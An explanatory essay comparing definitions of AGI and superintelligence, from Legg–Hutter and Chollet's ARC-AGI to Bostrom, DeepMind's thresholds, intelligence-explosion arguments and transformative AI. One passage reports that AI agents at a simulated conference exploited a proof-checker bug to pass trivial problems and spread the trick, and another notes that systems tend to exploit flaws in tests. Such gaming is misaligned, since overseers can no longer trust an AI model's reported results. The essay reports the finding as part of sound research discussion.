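In the first programming language, A's total is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5125. B's is 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525, so B is more intelligent. In the second language, A scores higher, 0.481 to 0.4125, although neither agent has changed.

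Switching languages can lengthen a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. The choice of language therefore matters little for many mathematical purposes, but here a single bit reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change this way. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they know of no elegant way to pick the right language. Majumdar proves a related result about thresholds, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system that had met a definition of AGI.

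The measure does give sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the program is useless in the others. A crude agent that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

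### AIXI

A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had devised a few years earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in. At each turn it considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Each new observation rules out some of these environments. AIXI works out every way the future could go after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

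No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time before they finish and others never finish, and no general method can tell which are which. Even if K were known for every environment, working through all the possible futures would be far too slow to be practical. The measure has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the right value without ever establishing that it has got there. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K.

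*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI and superintelligence on a scale with AIXI at the far end. It points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is the procedure that trains a language model rather than the finished model. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the set became broader.

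### Intelligence as efficient learning

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent in other ways, because nobody is born knowing chess. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines. Developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it any better at unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

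Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it does not already know. Each task contributes roughly this much:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest strategy that succeeds during practice would supply. If that strategy also works in the real test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the result.

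Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with a tenth of the solution. The first needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs 0.7 units and scores 0.5, so by this measure the first is twice as intelligent, although both are equally good at the task.

Chollet also uses the lengths of shortest programs to measure these quantities, so nobody can compute his formula exactly either. He offers it as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable, because few people would call a judge with forty years' experience less intelligent than her students, even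 if she learns new things more slowly than they do.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

To put the idea into practice, Chollet published a collection of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of a pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly.

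Chollet based the puzzles' design on the formula. To compare people and machines fairly despite differences in prior knowledge, the puzzles require only what some psychologists think people are born with, such as a grasp of small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words or cultural symbols. To limit experience, Chollet made every puzzle unique and included only a few examples with each. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them themselves and build the solutions into their systems.

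But the score is just the proportion of puzzles solved, which measures skill. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the test-taker hasn't practised on a great many similar puzzles. Chollet designed the test to stop developers from raising scores through such practice, but they seem to have done so anyway, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not, with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own numbering system for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI.

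ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency more directly. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan. To score each level, the test divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the system took, then squares the result. The baseline comes from ten members of the public. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 moves gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent. One that takes 50 moves gets 4 per cent, and the official test stops at that point. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

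This scoring ignores any thinking a system does between moves, so a system could match a person's moves while using far more computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter would leave computing power out of the definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They do care how quickly an agent learns from data, which is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 measures.

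Aguilera Briones worries that the puzzles may measure only an aptitude for puzzles of that kind. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not shown that success at them predicts success at anything else. He pointed out that similar tests predict people's success elsewhere, but the correlations between human abilities may not hold for machines. The foundation's own experiments give some reason for concern. Researchers built extra software around a model, designing the software with three of the ARC-AGI-3 games in mind. The software raised the model's score on a version of another game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the score on yet another game stayed at zero.

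### Whether people are general

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that "general" is the wrong word for this, because human ability is itself specialised. Evolution prepared people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, so walking feels easier to us than chess, even though it is much harder to program. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer very difficult, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

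Chollet agrees that people are specialised, and he has better evidence. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest point next. Only the first problem resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This argument is weaker because the theorem gives every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter point out that it does not apply to a measure that favours simple environments, and Chollet adds that the problems people meet are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems.

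Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported by Elon Musk, replied that the claim about human specialisation confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger. As Legg and Hutter had already noted, solving a problem eventually may take very little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions can be enough.

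Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. They don't expect one model to be good at everything at once. They think separate AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry, because a specialist with the same resources would probably be better at either job.

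The new term still relies on the human range, "any task humans can do", which they had criticised as a standard, and exceeding people across all of it is harder than matching them. They also leave "useful" undefined. Developers can make a system learn faster, just as they can make it more skilled, by giving it prior knowledge. A system that already knows 95 per cent of a task will master it very quickly, and this measure, unlike Chollet's, does not adjust for what the system already knew.

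The range of tasks humans can handle can be a useful standard for intelligence without being universal. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on the surface of Venus, and fitness is still a meaningful idea. Any measure needs a range of tasks, and he argues that the range relevant to humans is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the Legg–Hutter measure to tasks of current and future human interest.

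This seems right. A general hospital treats only people, yet "general" is still an accurate name for it. Goldfeder and colleagues object that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because basing that goal on human abilities may lead researchers to aim too low. That is a good reason not to treat the human range as a limit, but matching that range can still be a milestone.

### Two test cases

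A machine with expert skill at every existing task but no ability to learn anything new would do very well under OpenAI's Charter, at least until the work changed. It would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because it starts with the solutions and has nothing to learn. The speed measure of Goldfeder and colleagues gives no clear result, since the machine needs no time to learn the tasks it knows and would never master any others.

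A system's Legg–Hutter score depends on the form its knowledge takes. A fixed stock of facts would score little by itself, because an agent has to find out which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter make this point about libraries, which contain plenty of information but cannot use it. But the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up all its responses in a gigantic table. If the table had a good entry for every possible history of observations and rewards, the machine would react to new evidence exactly as a learner does and would score just as high. Nobody could build a table of that size, but Legg and Hutter accept the result, saying they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

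Chollet's verdict doesn't suit people who use the term AGI to warn about job losses, because a machine with every existing skill could take most jobs as soon as it was deployed. The verdict makes more sense over ten years, as new kinds of work appear that the machine can't do.

The opposite case is a system that learns quickly but starts with almost no knowledge. It needs some assumptions, because learning from data is impossible without them, and Chollet stresses that even babies have them. If the system started with a baby's assumptions and learned faster than any human, Chollet's measure would rank it very highly. Legg and Hutter's probably would too, since AIXI starts with little more than a preference for simple explanations. But ignorance still lowers a system's score on their measure. For example, if the available reward is 1/2 on the first turn and halves on each turn after that,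 an agent that earns nothing in its first three turns has lost seven-eighths of the total.

This learner would not meet any of the performance definitions on its first day. Legg and Hutter discuss the similar question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that doing a difficult task immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is the ability to learn it as quickly as the problem allows. That is a sensible account of intelligence but a less sensible test for AGI, because a system that could learn surgery cannot yet operate on anyone. For a machine the delay might be short, since its owners could teach it surgery once and then, as Gubrud pointed out, copy the trained system. The quick learner could therefore come to meet the performance definitions as well as Chollet's, but the machine that cannot learn would never meet Chollet's.

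## Superintelligence and its distance from the human level

A million copies of a fast-learning AI would together be hard to describe as merely human-level, even if no copy were more intelligent than an ordinary person. Whether they would count as a superintelligence depends on whom a superintelligence must outperform. Some writers compare it with the cleverest individual, others compare it with thousands of experts working together, and many don't specify.

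### Whom the machine has to beat

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A machine that did so in science, business and law, but wrote jokes only about as well as a good comedian, would not qualify.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) includes the ability to self-improve in its definition of ultraintelligence, which makes Good's conclusion that the machine could design better ones true by definition. Good's own definition is more useful because it leaves open whether a machine could be far cleverer than people and still be unable to improve itself.

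Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also took the best human brains as the standard, but required a superintelligence to surpass them only in "practically every field", so a machine that was not funny could still qualify. The fields he named included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence could be a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they do many things that no individual can, they are much worse than one person at others, such as holding a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "humans" as the standard rather than the best humans, which makes the definition slightly easier to meet.

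The book also describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better.

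Only the last of these has to think better than people do. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had earlier called a merely faster mind "weak" superintelligence. He wanted a stronger kind because speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one. There may likewise be thoughts that no human brain could have, however fast it ran. He added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that the three forms are initially good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others.

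Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much higher standard for superintelligence. They use AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually all tasks. It should also be at least ten times faster. If the group has 20,000 experts, the system has to do better in one year than they could with 200,000 person-years of work.

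The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. The experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then ask it for the answer, so no machine could beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it does just as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. A pocket calculator already meets this standard for long division, because human help would not improve its answers. Across all tasks the standard could be extremely high, because people may still be able to contribute to a powerful AI's work long after it has overtaken them. They rejected this definition partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could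 add nothing to the system's thinking, somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having.

### Four test cases

| Case | Good | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No |
| A large company | No | No | No |
| A typical human mind run 1,000 times faster | Doubtful | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Probably not |
| A million copies of an average worker | Probably not | Yes, if they work together well enough | Only if they outperform the experts |

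AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, so it fails every definition on breadth.

A large company does not qualify as a superintelligence, for different reasons. Good's definition requires a machine, Bostrom's requires an intellect, and DeepMind's standard requires a superintelligence to outperform companies. *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations are slow. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retailer, an employee can try to stop them, but no faster than a person acting alone. Placing the employee there may have been very clever, but the planning probably took months.

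The fast mind would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom as expecting a mind at ten thousand times human speed to write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, although this presumably excludes theses that need laboratory work. Even the slower of these two minds meets his definition of speed superintelligence. Good's definition is harder to apply, because it's unclear whether an ordinary person given a thousand years would discover general relativity or only become extremely well read. Under DeepMind's standard, this mind would have 1,000 years of thinking, compared with the experts' 200,000. It might still outperform them on problems where each step depends on the one before, since none of the experts can think for more than ten years.

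A million copies of an average worker do a million years of work each year, five times as much as the experts do in ten years. But because the copies are all average, none is in the top 1 per cent at any given skill, while a million people chosen at random would include about 10,000 who are. The copies could train for different jobs, as people do. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That case combines numbers with speed, so it doesn't show that numbers alone would be enough for superintelligence.

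### From matching people to surpassing them

Many people who expect AGI think that a machine at the human level would already be a superintelligence, or would become one almost at once. Their argument has two premises:

1. Software has advantages that brains lack. Its owners can copy it, run it faster and give it more memory, and what one copy learns can be passed to the others.
2. AI develops unevenly. By the time a system catches up with people at its worst task, it will be far ahead of them at many others.

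They conclude that a machine will pass the human level as soon as it reaches it.

The first premise concerns what happens after a machine reaches the human level. Bostrom argued in 1998 that even if nobody improved the software, faster chips would double an AI's speed every 18 months, and "a few more doublings" would produce a weak superintelligence. Like Gubrud, he pointed out that the owners of a trained AI could copy it instead of training another. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI can move to a better computer and current models can take in several books within seconds. They expect these advantages to grow as computing improves.

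The second premise is that when a system first matches people at every task, it will already surpass them at many. Suppose that human performance is 1 on every task, and a system scores 1,000 at arithmetic, 100 at recalling facts, 5 at programming and 0.5 at running a long project. If engineers then double its score on projects, the system matches people at that task and beats them at the other three. Genewein and colleagues accept this reasoning and expect that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks".

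A system that is superhuman on many tasks is not necessarily a superintelligence, which must be far ahead of people on virtually all tasks. The system in the example only matches people at running long projects, which make up a good deal of valuable work. The second premise therefore supports the claim that a machine at parity with people would be more capable overall than a person. The further step to superintelligence depends on copying, speed, memory and shared experience.

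### What copies cost and how well they cooperate

Every copy needs its own share of computing power, so if the first AGI fills a data centre, a second one needs another. Running it faster also costs money or requires waiting for better chips. At Bostrom's rate of one doubling every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 years, which is soon by historical standards but not "as soon as parity is reached".

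Costs have recently been falling faster than this, because both programs and chips have become more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The owner of one human-level system could run about 4,000 for the same price in six years. However, more advanced systems may need more computing power, and developers may use much of their computing power for research. The objection seems to mean that the step would take several years rather than happen immediately, unless the first AGI is already cheap to run.

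Extra memory is useful only to a system that can store new experience in it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but a machine that matched people would be able to do this, so the objection applies to current systems more than to the argument. Genewein and colleagues briefly mention a subtler problem with sharing experience, which is that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For example, a recording of a driver's hands on the wheel doesn't show what she saw that made her turn.

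Copies also have to cooperate. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately are only a bit faster than one. Groups do best when a job splits into independent parts, and they lose time to communication. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objects that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two researchers, because researchers bring different ideas and training while the AIs are clones.

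Groups of AIs might be easier to manage than groups of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. However, they describe an experiment in which easy communication did harm. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. Nobody yet knows how quickly the ability of such groups grows with their size, or for which tasks.

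### Waiting for the world

Speed and numbers help least when the answer depends on the physical world. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the doctors think. Chemical reactions and building work also take time. Computers can't simulate an economy or a living organism precisely enough to replace observation.

Suppose a group of experts needs nine years of thinking and one year of experiments to solve a problem. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about three days but still has to wait a year for the experiments. It therefore solves the problem 9.9 times faster than the group, just short of the tenfold margin that DeepMind's researchers ask for. If the experiments take five of the ten years, it is only twice as fast.

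A quality superintelligence would presumably need fewer experiments because it would choose them well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. This is easy to imagine in mathematics and software, but in medicine, progress that fast seems to require either excellent simulations or clinical trials that skip patient follow-up if it is to happen within months.

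The limit this objection describes would apply to any superintelligence, however far above the human level, and it applies equally to people. A machine might still think far better than people do, but thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily let it achieve a thousand times as much.

### Machines that design machines

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to lead to an "intelligence explosion". People would design that machine, and it would be far better than them at all intellectual activities, including design. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and so one better than itself. Its successor could do the same. This argument does not depend on copying or on extra speed.

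The argument from self-improvement starts from a machine that is already far above people. If a machine only matched its designers, the same reasoning would imply only that it could design a machine as good as itself. To get an intelligence explosion from that level, the argument needs another premise, most obviously that the machine can be copied in large numbers. Genewein and colleagues think AGI would probably speed up AI research even if it were no better at it than people, because a company could run so many fast researchers at once.

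How much each generation improves on the last also matters. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers relies here on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If the thesis is true, even small steps eventually add up to superintelligence.

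*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Toby Walsh paper to which Yampolskiy was replying, argues that most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns. If each gain is half the previous one, a system can improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2. But this limit depends on the first gain. A first gain of 10, followed by gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, would take the total from 1 towards 21. Diminishing returns of this kind guarantee a limit, but it need not be near the human level. It is also unclear what doubling someone's intelligence means, except for speed, where it means thinking the same thoughts in half the time.

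Some writers expect a literal singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for this when improvement comes in separate generations. The generations must take a finite total time, and their gains must add up to infinity. If every generation takes at least a month, perhaps because someone has to make new chips, there is no singularity, no matter how large the gains.

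One of the paper's examples meets both conditions for a singularity with modest gains. The nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to capability. If the first generation takes a year, the singularity comes after about 100 years. Yet in the first ten years capability rises by only about ten units, much as it would at a steady one unit a year. Superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, so rapid growth without a singularity is more relevant to it. A system that doubled its capability every year would never reach a singularity, but after ten years it would be about 1,000 times more capable.

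In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have failed to support the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He doubts that growth would continue for long enough. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists five of his reasons. One is that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it deserves very little credence without extraordinary evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find.

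There is good evidence for the second reason. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that training 18 times as many people takes years, whereas a company with enough computers could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. They estimate that the effective supply of computing power, which counts better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. This is a strong reply for the thinking involved in research, but the artificial researchers would still have to run experiments, which may get more expensive too.

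Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, and there is now a little. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as late the year before, and attributed this mostly to AI agents helping with research. But a single doubling doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating for long, and Anthropic redacted so much of the report that outsiders can't easily check it. Even if growth slows down, as Thorstad expects, that would mainly be evidence against the singularity. Machines could still pass Bostrom's threshold during a short burst of progress, or without any acceleration.

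### Four routes and their obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, including self-improvement. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one would probably help the others.

| Route | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Shortage of good data; cost of chips and energy |
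| New methods | Systems that learn from less data or use less energy | Breakthroughs are unpredictable, and ideas get harder to find |
| Groups | Many AGIs dividing work as a company or market does | Coordination takes effort and computing power |
| Self-improvement | AI that does AI research | Experiments take time; progress is hard to measure |

The shortage of data may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But a system can spend extra computing power on improving its answers and then learn from the best of them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in roughly this way, by learning from games against itself. The best answers are harder to identify in most other subjects, which don't have a clear winner.

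That difference causes what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A system can't improve reliably without a way to identify which changes are improvements. Below the human level, developers can compare its answers with those of experts. Above that level, experts may be unable to judge the answers, and systems under pressure to raise their scores tend to exploit flaws in the test, as the agents at the simulated conference did. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence illustrates this difficulty, because nobody will hire 20,000 experts for ten years to test whether a machine can outperform them.

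Another possible obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", concerns the quality of thought. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, argues that systems trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. A model trained on as much text as current ones, but containing only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The comparison is a little unfair, since no human got there directly either. It took many people several centuries, with experiments along the way.

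Recent successes don't settle whether the barrier exists. An AI system has proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. That is far beyond most people, but it is an advance within existing mathematics. Demis Hassabis has proposed the harder test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. If the barrier does exist, it limits each system separately, so a very large group of fast systems might still outperform any human organisation at most tasks.

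Societies could also choose to slow down. After a serious accident or large job losses, governments might require licences or cap capabilities, though competition between countries would discourage such limits. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these obstacles will stop progress and which will only delay it. They do think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs, and none of the obstacles explains why progress should stop at that level.

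### When "a superintelligence matching human thinking" makes sense

The phrase makes sense if "matching" means "at least matching", because any superintelligence is at least as good as a person at mental work.

The phrase also makes sense if the machine thinks as people do but runs much faster or in many more copies. Bostrom calls these speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. A human could have had each of the machine's thoughts, but the machine has far more of them in a day. People who count the fast human mind in the table as a superintelligence are already using the phrase in this sense.

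A machine might also match a different expert in each field, which would give it more breadth than any individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their own much higher threshold.

The phrase "human-level superintelligence" is a contradiction if both words refer to the same people, the same tasks and the same measure of success. A system that is only about as good as the median adult at most cognitive tasks, even counting its speed and its ability to run as many copies, can't also be far better than that adult at virtually all of them.

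## The definitions used by effective altruists and AI safety researchers

A foundation deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI needs some idea of what a machine could do to the world, and when, but not whether it thinks like a person. Many effective altruists and AI safety researchers have therefore replaced the term AGI or redefined it. Some of their definitions are based on AI's effect on society. Others are based on whether AI can take over research, especially research on AI itself, or on how long it can work without help.

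### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make AI risk a major priority. He set the threshold so high because he thought a funder should ask whether a cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and he expected that most could not.

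This definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with such a change.
2. It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
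3. It is itself the main cause of such a change, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The second condition resembles the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but adds a base year and a limit on cost. Because of the base year, translation would still count for as much as it did in 2016 even if machines made it almost free.

A transformative system need not be general. Karnofsky's examples include AI that speeds up a few important sciences but is limited at everything else. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds an early version of this approach in the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. In 1965 Simon discussed machines that could replace people in any role in an organisation, and he described their impact in purely economic terms.

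The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* says that AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities, while transformative AI refers to effects. Defining AI by its effects has the drawback that nobody can test a system for its effect on history before it has had one. If governments banned a very capable system, it might never transform anything. Karnofsky's condition about jobs avoids this problem because it depends only on what AI is able to do, but his other two conditions require the change to happen.

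People also disagree about how large the change has to be. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some writers used the term for changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant much more drastic changes. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change.

### Automating research

Five years later, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focused on one way AI could be transformative, which he called a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to drop what he called the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate over AGI.

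PASTA could be a collection of systems. One might write papers and another check them for errors, while "manager" AIs divide up the work. The collection could automate research even if no single system in it was general.

Karnofsky argues that the number of human minds limits innovation, and that this number grows slowly. PASTA would remove this limit, because its systems could copy themselves. If they were also as good as people at finding ways to make more PASTA systems, progress could become explosive even if no system was cleverer than a person.

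"Essentially all" may be a higher threshold than the argument needs. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly. People still have to do the remaining five days' worth, but research is about 20 times faster without full automation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones mainly by the automation of AI research. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since revised its milestones. The table combines definitions from its *AI Futures Model* (2025) with newer wording from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

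| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
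| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions describe a choice that a company could face, which makes them more concrete than a long list of tasks. But a company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still do best with both. If AI alone produced 100 units of research a year, people alone produced 60 and the two together produced 130, the AI would count as a Superhuman AI Researcher even though people still added 30 units. In December 2025 the group had described this milestone as making all human researchers obsolete, which sounds much harder to reach.

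The definition of superintelligence requires a numerical scale. If the median professional scores 50 at some task and the best human scores 80, the best human leads by 30 points, so a superintelligence must score 80 + 2 × 30 = 140. For many tasks, such as running a company or writing a novel, nobody has a scale on which doubling a lead has a clear meaning.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. METR (2025) reported significant disagreement about whether faster AI research would transform the economy, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive well before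 transformative AI, or without it.

### Time and independence

Although some in these circles avoid the term AGI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned mainly with preventing suffering on a vast scale, uses it for a system capable of "the expert pursuit of virtually any task or objective". Its *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) starts from Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, because the agents best at this are the most likely to shape the future. By this standard, someone with a high IQ but no willpower may not be very intelligent overall.

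80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, uses AGI to mean roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. But its article *The case for AGI by 2030* treats the exact line as arbitrary and less important than whether AI can speed up AI research.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced the single threshold with a scale of time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when they have time t for each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI can write an operating system or make new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI beats experts at almost everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into parts. Ngo thought the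 systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

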